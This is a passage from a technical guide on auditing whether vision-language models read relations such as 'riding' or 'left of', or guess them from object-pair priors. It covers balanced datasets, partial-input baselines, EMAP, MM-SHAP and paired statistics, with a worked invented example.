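A tester who cannot be sure that a combination is new can at least choose a rare one. To build the UnRel dataset, Peyre and colleagues searched the web for 76 unusual triplets, such as a person riding a giraffe, and collected more than 1,000 images. They labeled every instance of each triplet in these images so that a missing label would not make a correct prediction count as an error.

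The model has to rank the object pairs in these images above the pairs in an ordinary test set. Given the true boxes, the team's model had a mean average precision of 62.6, against 38.4 for a random ranking. When an object detector supplied the boxes, the scores fell to 9.9 and 4.2, so finding the objects was much of the difficulty.

In UnRel, the usual relation is the wrong answer, so a model that follows the prior scores poorly. But a model can gain an advantage simply by avoiding common relations. The subtraction methods of the previous section sometimes do this when they replace a sensible "on" with an unlikely action. A set of unusual relations therefore needs ordinary counterparts, such as a person standing next to a giraffe, and the model should score only when it gets both the unusual relation and its counterpart right. Winoground's group score works on the same principle.

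UnRel's small size is another weakness. Yang and colleagues note that it has only 76 distinct triplets because someone had to think of each one, while the annotators for their own dataset, SpatialSense, produced 13,229.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

A tester can rarely list every cue that a model might use in ordinary photographs. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* by adding a cue of their own. They gave each photograph in two captioned datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, a unique number, which they overlaid across the top in handwritten digits and added to the end of its captions. The number is unrelated to the scene, but it is enough to match a caption to its photograph.

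The team then fine-tuned CLIP on these data and trained a smaller two-encoder model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models matched captions and photographs perfectly when the numbers were present at test time. Without them, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning. VSE++ had learned nothing useful from the original content of the photographs and captions, even though all of it was still there during training.

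To check whether the numbers were spoiling the images or the text, Bleeker and colleagues repeated the training with numbers on only the photographs or only the captions, so that the numbers couldn't help with matching. CLIP's performance did not drop, and VSE++'s dropped only a little, mainly on COCO with numbers on the captions.

#### From a perfect cue to a partial one

A unique number is a far stronger cue than an object-pair prior, which is often wrong. The team also tried weaker versions, in which each pair drew a random number of n bits and several pairs could share the same one. During training, the model has to tell the correct caption from the others in a batch. With a batch of B pairs, the chance that a given pair has a number to itself is

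(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(B − 1)

In a batch of 128, for example, the chance that a pair's number is unique is 88% with 10 bits and practically zero with 4 bits. Four bits still help, because they narrow the choice from 128 captions to about 9. The more bits the team used, the further performance fell once the numbers were removed. With zero bits, when every pair had the same number, CLIP's performance did not change.

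Two remedies reduced the damage without removing it. One made the model reconstruct the meaning of the whole caption from its vector, and the other disturbed the features the model was currently using to tell pairs apart.

These experiments test whole-caption matching, not relations. The same approach would work for relations if a tester put a small mark on most of the training images that show "left", then moved the mark to the images that show "right".

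### Left and right in artificial scenes

Artificial scenes can also leave out the prior entirely. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small CLIP-style models on images made of a single row of ten pixels. Each object is one pixel with a number for its type, and a caption might be "17 is on the left of 19". Every pair of training objects appears in both orders equally often, so a model can't predict the order from the names.

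In a typical run, the training images showed 20 object types one at a time, but only 15 of them in pairs. The test used pairs made from the other 5. Only the combinations were new, which removes the main ambiguity in VSR's split by concept.

The models learned to match captions to these new pairs. Training on more object types helped a great deal, while showing each pair in more positions made little difference. Presumably, a model can memorise the pairs when there are few types but does better to learn a rule that works for any object when there are many. A version with 4 × 4 images reached 98% on unseen pairs.

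#### How the models tell left from right

The researchers simplified the image encoder to one layer and looked at its attention, the weights that decide how much each pixel contributes to the summary of the image. Each pixel enters the model as the sum of a vector for its content, e, and a vector for its position, p. The attention score between the summary token c and pixel j is then mainly the sum of four terms, where W is a learned matrix:

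e_c W e_j + e_c W p_j + p_c W e_j + p_c W p_j

The second term depends on pixel j's position but not its content. In the models that generalised, this term changed steadily from one side of the image to the other. Suppose it adds 1.0 more to the right-hand object than to the left-hand one, and the content terms add 0.4 more to object 19 than to object 17. The right-hand object's total is then higher by 1.4 if it is object 19 and by 0.6 if it is object 17. It gets more attention either way, so the encoder can record which object is on the right.

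When the researchers set the second term to zero in a trained model, its accuracy on unseen pairs fell to about 50%. The model could still tell which two objects were present but not their order. This is stronger evidence than a high score alone because it shows which part of the computation handles the relation.

#### The cue in these scenes

A model can still partly guess on such a test. An object at the far left of the row is to the left of anything else in the image. If the positions are random, a rule that uses the position of only one object would get the order right in 7 cases out of 9, or 78%. A score of 75% would therefore be weak evidence that a model compares the two objects. To prevent this kind of guessing, a tester can keep one object at the same pixel and move only the other from one side of it to the other.

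The scenes are also much simpler than photographs. Position fully defines left and right, so the results don't show how a model would learn "riding" or "feeding". Yamamoto and colleagues found a similar mechanism in a small model that generates text, but they leave open whether large models trained on photographs work this way.

### Building a balanced set and checking it for leaks

1. Choose relations that exclude one another, and write down what each one means and whose left and right count. Otherwise, a model may lose points for taking the other viewpoint.
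2. Choose objects that could plausibly stand in every relation on the list. A mug and a plate work better than a mug and a table, because neither has a usual place relative to the other.
3. Photograph every pair of objects in every relation, with the same camera position and background. If staging isn't possible, find two photographs for each caption, one that makes it true and one that makes it false.
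4. Move the whole arrangement around the frame, so that the place of one object doesn't give away the place of the other.
5. Have several people label the items without seeing the intended answers. If one item in a set fails, drop the whole set, or the balance is lost. Keep all the items of a set on the same side of any split between training and test data.
6. Train partial-input baselines on part of the set and test them on the rest. Use the names alone, the boxes alone, the names with the boxes, the position of each object alone, and the image with both objects painted out. The names-only baseline should be at chance. The others may do better, and their scores belong beside the model's, separately for each relation.
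7. Plant a known leak in a copy of the set, such as a small mark on most of the "left" images, and repeat the previous step with the full image as input. If the baseline doesn't find the mark, it may be missing real leaks as well.
8. Rotate the answer options, and ask a true and a false question about each image. Then reword the questions, and swap the objects while reversing the relation, so that "the mug is left of the plate" becomes "the plate is right of the mug". The labels should stay the same, but this needs checking. When the author of *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* answered 100 such swapped questions from the images, 10 of the answers disagreed with the labels that had been carried over.
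9. Score whole sets or opposite pairs as well as single images. To calculate margins of error, resample the object pairs instead of the photographs, since photographs of the same two objects are not independent.
10. Give the number of items for each relation. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, Claude 4.6 scored 100% on "behind" and 76% on "left of". But there were 314 items for "left of" and only 3 for "behind", and a coin toss would get all 3 right one time in eight.
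11. Keep some of the photographs private, and take new ones from time to time. If a model does much better on the published photographs than on new ones made in the same way, it may have trained on them.

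## What a fall or a steady score proves

When testers cannot build a balanced set, they often have to use an ordinary benchmark, remove part of the input and interpret the resulting score. A fall has several possible explanations, and so does a steady score or the score of a baseline that never had the full input.

### A weak baseline does not clear a dataset

If a partial-input baseline scores at chance, that part of the input probably doesn't reveal the answer by itself, but the full input may still contain a trivial cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with two datasets built for the purpose. Both are for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

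In the first dataset, every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the name of the label. A model that reads only the hypothesis can't beat one in three, while a model that reads both gets everything right. A premise-only baseline would expose this leak, so the second dataset hides the label from both baselines. It adds one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

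| Premise word | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so it is useless alone.

A test of relations can leak in the same way. Suppose the captions are "the man is riding the horse" and "the man is leading the horse", each true half the time, and the model must answer "true" or "false". All the riding photographs come from an arena and all the leading photographs from a field. A baseline that receives only the caption or only the background scores 50%. A model that receives both scores 100% without seeing the man or the horse. So it is worth training another baseline on the caption and the image with both objects painted out.

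Feng and colleagues also looked for such leaks in SNLI, a real dataset whose premises are photo captions. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the first model had missed. They count this as a leak because the extra noun seems useless to people, but it can sometimes help. In one of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, so a person might reasonably guess that the train is a toy.

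### A strong baseline does not show that the model uses the shortcut

Conversely, a baseline that does well doesn't prove that every model trained on the data takes the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Trained on SNLI, it scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

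They chose items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed but kept the hypothesis. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted this by putting the girl in a green field, and the new premise made it true by putting her in the Sahara.

A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get most of these items wrong. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, while the word-counting model scored 16%. RoBERTa also scored about 75% on another 300 items from a related dataset. It mostly did not depend on the shortcut, even though the shortcut was available. Its accuracy was 76% to 90% for five of the six label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The hypothesis may still have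 influenced those answers, or the edits may have been harder to interpret.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the edit by replacing one part of the input with the same part from another item chosen at random. They then counted how often the model changed its answer. Reliance on the shortcut depended on the dataset. On MNLI, another inference dataset, the best hypothesis-only baseline beat always guessing the most common label by 26 points, and full models changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of the swaps. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input baselines beat the most-common-label guess by even more, yet full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

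The team also swapped images. On VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, BLIP changed its answer in 65% of the image swaps and 90% of the question swaps. By the paper's own definition, these figures indicate more attention to text than to images, although the paper concludes the opposite about the models. The image figure should not reach 100%, because the old answer is sometimes still correct after a swap. This was true in 4 of the 25 image swaps that the team checked by hand, usually because the answer was "no" for both images.

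A random image is too easy a replacement for testing whether a model reads relations. It will rarely contain the original's objects, such as a man and a horse, so even a model that only recognises objects will change its answer. The replacement should show the same kinds of object in a different relation.

### Why a score falls

A score can fall because the edit removed evidence the model was using, or because the edited input is unlike anything in the model's training data. *BASED-XAI* (2022) repeats a warning from Hooker and colleagues that a tester can't tell these two causes apart without retraining the model.

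The edit may also supply false evidence. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deleting information from "spoofing", in which the replacement misleads the model. A black rectangle over a horse removes the horse but also adds a black object that the man appears to be sitting on.

Training a model on ablated inputs makes them familiar to it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that this worked for text models with every kind of replacement it tried. But training also changes the model, which may learn to use the arena even if the original used the rider's legs. Its score then shows how well a model can do with the remaining input, not what the original model was using.

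Without retraining the model, a tester can compare the fall in the relation score with the fall from replacing random tokens. The tester can also ask an unrelated question about the same edited image, such as whether the sky is cloudy. If accuracy on that question falls just as much, the edit probably damaged the image in general. If only the relation score falls, the removed part probably mattered for the relation, though possibly because the model recognised an object there and guessed the relation from it.

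### Why a score stays steady

If a score stays the same after an ablation, the model may be guessing from a prior that the ablation left intact, or it may be reading the relation from a second cue, such as the pose of the remaining object. Because of this second possibility, the tester should also remove both objects together.

A score also stays steady when it was at chance to begin with. Some models reach chance by always giving the same answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, tested four models on VALSE, a benchmark whose foils differ from the true caption in one phrase. The models either chose between the true caption and the foil or judged one caption at a time. The results for spatial relations were:

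| Model | Choosing between two captions | Judging one caption | True captions accepted | Foils rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 84% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 79% | 58% | 30% | 86% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 73% | 52% | 99% | 4% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 84% | 59% | 93% | 25% |

BakLLaVA rejected every caption. If it goes on doing so, its single-caption score will be exactly 50% whatever a tester removes from the image.

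Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the gap between the first two columns mainly to language priors, because a model that receives both captions can pick the more plausible one. But a fixed preference for "yes" or "no" would also produce a gap, because that preference cancels out when the model compares two captions. Running the two-caption version without the image would help separate these explanations.

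### EMAP: removing only the combination

An ablation removes the image or the caption. EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection, instead removes whatever the model gets from combining them. Hessel and Lee (2020) introduced it in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*

A model is additive if its score is a number for the caption plus a number for the image. Such a model can prefer plausible captions and clear photographs, but its preference between two captions is the same for every photograph. EMAP finds the additive scores closest to the real ones, by squared error:

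1. Score every caption with every image, including the mismatched pairs.
2. For each pair, add the caption's average score to the image's average score.
3. Subtract the average of all the scores.

Take two photographs and two captions with these invented scores:

| | "riding" | "leading" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of riding | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Photograph of leading | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

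The model picks the right caption for both photographs. The additive score for the riding photograph with "riding" is 3 + 3 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the full set is:

| | "riding" | "leading" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of riding | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Photograph of leading | 2.5 | 1.5 |

"Riding" now leads by 1 for both photographs, so the additive version gets one of them wrong. EMAP has subtracted 1.5 from the score of each correct match and added 1.5 to the score of each wrong one. That 1.5 is a quarter of s₁₁ + s₂₂ − s₁₂ − s₂₁, and an item passes GroupMatch when that expression is positive.

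A model that only follows the prior might score the riding photograph 4 and 2, and the leading photograph 3 and 1. These scores are already additive, so EMAP doesn't change them.

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on artificial data that no additive model could solve. Applying EMAP lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance (50%). The accuracy of LXMERT, then a leading model, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another set of visual questions. LXMERT was therefore combining the question with the image on both datasets.

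The results were different on seven tasks that used social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. In six of them, EMAP made almost no difference. In one, a model able to combine text and image scored 80.9% and a purely additive one 76.1%, but the first model's EMAP scored 80.7%, so its advantage must have come from something other than combining the two.

#### What EMAP cannot show

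A fall under EMAP doesn't show that the model reads relations, because matching the word "horse" to a horse in the image also combines the caption with the image. The test can show something about relations only if the competing images contain the same objects.

A steady score also doesn't mean that the task never needs both inputs. There are 16 possible yes/no rules for combining one yes/no fact about the text with one about the image, and Hessel and Lee show that an additive model can reproduce 14 of them. The two exceptions are "the facts match" and "the facts differ". EMAP suits balanced sets because mirrored captions follow the first exception. A caption is true when it and the photograph both show riding or both show leading.

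EMAP also takes a lot of computation. A set of 1,000 items needs a million scores, one for each pairing of an image with a caption, although Hessel and Lee suggest averaging over random samples of 500 items, which need 250,000 each. Most of the pairs are mismatched, and a model may behave oddly when the caption has nothing to do with the photograph.

### MM-SHAP: sharing out the credit

EMAP compares accuracies, but *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) argues that accuracy is the wrong basis for measuring how much a model uses its inputs. A model can use the image and still be wrong, in which case removing the image does not lower its accuracy. A model may also use the image to reject a false caption, such as one about a cat paired with a photograph of a dog. Without the photograph it will probably reject the caption again, so the image seems not to have mattered.

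MM-SHAP measures changes in the model's output instead, whether or not the output is correct. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players here are the words of the caption and the patches of the image. The method masks many different subsets of them and averages how much the output changes when it restores each one. It then adds up the sizes of these contributions, ignoring their signs:

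text share = total for words ÷ (total for words + total for patches)

The calculation is easier to follow with the whole caption as one player and the whole photograph as the other. Suppose a model gives these probabilities that the caption fits:

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Caption only | 0.60 |
| Photograph only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Adding the caption raises the probability by 0.10 when the photograph is missing and by 0.40 when it is present, so the caption's credit is the average, 0.25. The photograph's credit is the average of 0.00 and 0.30, or 0.15. The text share is 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or 62.5%.

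The model needs both inputs for 0.30 of the total 0.40 rise, and the method splits that 0.30 equally between them. Very different models can therefore have the same text share. If each input alone leaves the probability at 0.50 and both together raise it to 0.90, the text share is 50%. If each alone raises it to 0.70 and both together raise it to 0.90, the share is also 50%, although this second model never combines the inputs. *MultiSHAP* (2025) addresses this by measuring the joint effect of each word and image patch separately.

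#### What the shares have shown

On VALSE, the average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. CLIP's even balance is not evidence that it reads relations, since it ranked the true caption above the foil on only 64% of the spatial items.

VALSE's counting items show the same limit. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% when the true captions contained small numbers to 42.6% when the foils did, which suggests a bias toward small numbers. Its text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, but it also means that the text share didn't reveal the bias.

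A 2024 paper reported text shares of 85% to 97% for four text-generating models on VQA v2. These shares don't show that the models hardly use the image, because the text includes the question, and no model can answer without it.

The shares also depend on the masking method, since black patches can distort a model's output here as much as in an ordinary ablation. A caption and image with 40 parts need 81 masked runs, and even then the result for a single item is approximate.

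#### Separating text, image and their combination

Partial information decomposition divides the information behind a model's answers into what only the text provides, what only the image provides, what both provide, and what appears only when the model combines them. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied it to 26 open models on four benchmarks, one of which, Reefknot, tests for false relations.

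The models combined image and text much less on Reefknot than on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found the same difference with 20 models, and put the text-only share on Reefknot above 60%. This fits the idea that models guess relations more than they guess objects. But Reefknot has four answer options and POPE has two, so the benchmarks differ in more than whether they test relations or objects. The method also has to estimate what the model would answer from the image or the text alone, which Xiu and colleagues do by replacing the other input with noise.

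### Comparing two runs on the same items

The full and ablated runs use the same items, so a tester should compare them item by item. Write n for the number of items, b for those that the model gets right only with the full input, and c for those that it gets right only with the ablated input:

fall = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the fall. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the score difference on each item, because this usually gives a narrower interval than comparing two averages.

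Both counts belong in the report. With 1,000 items, an unchanged score could mean that b and c are both 5, or that both are 150. In the second case, the ablation changed at least 300 answers. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also argues for reporting both counts when comparing a model with a simple predictor.

Some answers change even without an ablation if the model samples its words at random. Running the full input twice shows how many change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check.

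As with balanced sets, the confidence interval should come from resampling whole groups of related items. Treating related items as independent can make the interval much too narrow. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones when models answered the same item repeatedly.

A small or uncertain fall doesn't prove that the score is steady. The tester should decide in advance how large a change counts as negligible, say 3 points either way, and call the score steady only if the whole interval for the change lies within that range.

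#### Items where the prior is right and where it is wrong

Averages over all items hide the most useful comparison. The frequency baseline divides the items into those where the commonest relation is correct and those where it isn't. If the prior is right on a share w of the items,

accuracy = w × accuracy where the prior is right + (1 − w) × accuracy where it is wrong

A model that always follows the prior scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. If w is 80%, its overall accuracy is still 80%.

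The split should come from the table. Splitting by the tested model's own blind answers would lower its later score, as the filter in *Mirage* did. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual poses or partly hidden objects, so people should answer the questions in both groups too.

### An audit from start to finish

This invented example uses a set of 1,000 photographs, four for each of 250 pairs of objects. Each photograph comes with two captions that have the same nouns but different relations, and only one caption is true. A frequency table built from other images picks the true caption for 800 of the photographs.

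The set pairs each of the 200 items that the table gets wrong with one that it gets right. Both photographs in a pair show the same kinds of object and have the same two captions.

Two models both score 84%. One reads relations and the other mostly guesses them, but the tester doesn't know that yet.

| Test | Reading model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | 84% | 84% |
| No image | 70% | 81% |
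| Both nouns masked in the captions | 79% | 63% |
| Equally many other words masked | 82% | 82% |
| Both objects removed from the image | 64% | 82% |
| Equally many random tokens replaced | 82% | 83% |
| Prior subtracted, with α fixed at 1 | 81% | 66% |
| 800 items where the prior is right | 85% | 98% |
| 200 items where the prior is wrong | 80% | 28% |
| Both photographs of a matched pair right | 68% | 27% |

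1. **Compare the full scores with the table.** Both models are 4 points above the table's 80%. Nothing in these scores separates them.

2. **Take away the image.** The guessing model loses 50 correct answers and gains 20, a fall of 3.0 points with an interval from 1.4 to 4.6. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give −0.3 to 6.3, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the image made no difference. There are four photographs for each pair of objects, so the interval needs widening. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the interval becomes 0.9 to 5.1. The image helps this model a little.

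The reading model loses 210 correct answers and gains 70, a net fall of 14 points. Its blind score of 70% shows that it has learned the prior too, but not that it relies on the prior when it has the image.

3. **Mask the nouns in the captions.** The captions still differ in their relation word, so this doesn't create the ties that affected Winoground. The guessing model falls by 21 points and the reading model by 5, while masking other words costs each of them 2. The guessing model evidently needs the nouns. A steady score would have been harder to interpret, because a model can also recognise the objects in the photograph and guess from those.

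4. **Remove the objects from the image.** The reading model falls by 20 points, against 2 for random tokens. It does worse than with no image at all, so the gaps probably misled it as well as removing evidence. The guessing model barely changes. It started well above chance, which leaves a prior or a remaining visual cue as the explanation.

5. **Subtract the prior.** The reading model keeps most of its accuracy and the guessing model loses 18 points. This agrees with the other results but adds little, since the subtraction also removes useful knowledge.

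6. **Split the items by the prior.** Where the prior is wrong, the reading model gets 160 of 200 right and the guessing model 56. Without the image, they got 60 and 40 of these right. The image is therefore worth 50 points to the reading model and 8 to the guessing model. A remaining visual cue can't explain the guessing model's steady score in step 4, because the model does badly on these items even when nothing is missing.

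7. **Score the matched pairs.** The guessing model's 27% is close to the 25% expected from random choices, but its choices aren't random. It is nearly always right on the photograph with the usual relation and usually wrong on the other. EMAP would bring both models to 50% on the single photographs in these pairs, because an additive model has to choose the same caption for both. The reading model would fall from 82.5% and the guessing model from 63%.

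8. **Look for other shortcuts.** The tester trains a baseline on the names and boxes, and it gets 58% of the 200 items right where the prior is wrong. Another baseline, trained on the captions and the images with both objects painted out, gets 52%. The reading model's 80% is well above both.

The tester can conclude that the guessing model relies mainly on the object-pair prior and uses the image a little. The reading model distinguishes the relations in this set using more than the object names, simple layout or background. It may still fail on relations that the set doesn't contain, or use a cue that neither baseline could learn.

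### Result patterns and what they allow

| Result | What a tester can conclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A names-only baseline scores at chance | The names alone probably don't give the answer away | A cue in the layout, the background or a combination of inputs |
| A names-only baseline scores high | The dataset offers a shortcut | The model may not use it |
| The blind score is close to the full score | The image adds little accuracy on this set | The model may read the relation on items where a guess would also work |
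| The blind score is far below the full score | The image matters | The model may use the objects, layout or background instead of the relation |
| The score falls no more than in the random-token control | The removed part has no clear special role | Another part may have supplied the same information |
| The score falls much more than in the control | The edited part affects the answer | The edit may have misled the model, or the model may need the object only to guess |
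| The score is steady and was at chance from the start | Nothing about what the model uses | Any explanation |
| The score is steady, and low where the prior is wrong | The model probably follows the prior | The items may be harder for other reasons |
| The score is steady, and high where the prior is wrong | The object-pair prior can't explain the result | A second visual cue, or a gap that reveals the object's position |
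| EMAP leaves the score unchanged | Combining caption and image adds no accuracy on this set | The model may combine them where it makes no difference to the score |
| EMAP lowers the score | Combining caption and image helps | The model may only match object names to objects |
| MM-SHAP gives text and image equal shares | Both inputs affect the output | The model may not combine them, or may use them wrongly |
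| Pair accuracy is high with the same objects, and above the layout and background baselines | The model distinguishes these relations by more than the tested shortcuts | An untested cue, or failure on other relations |
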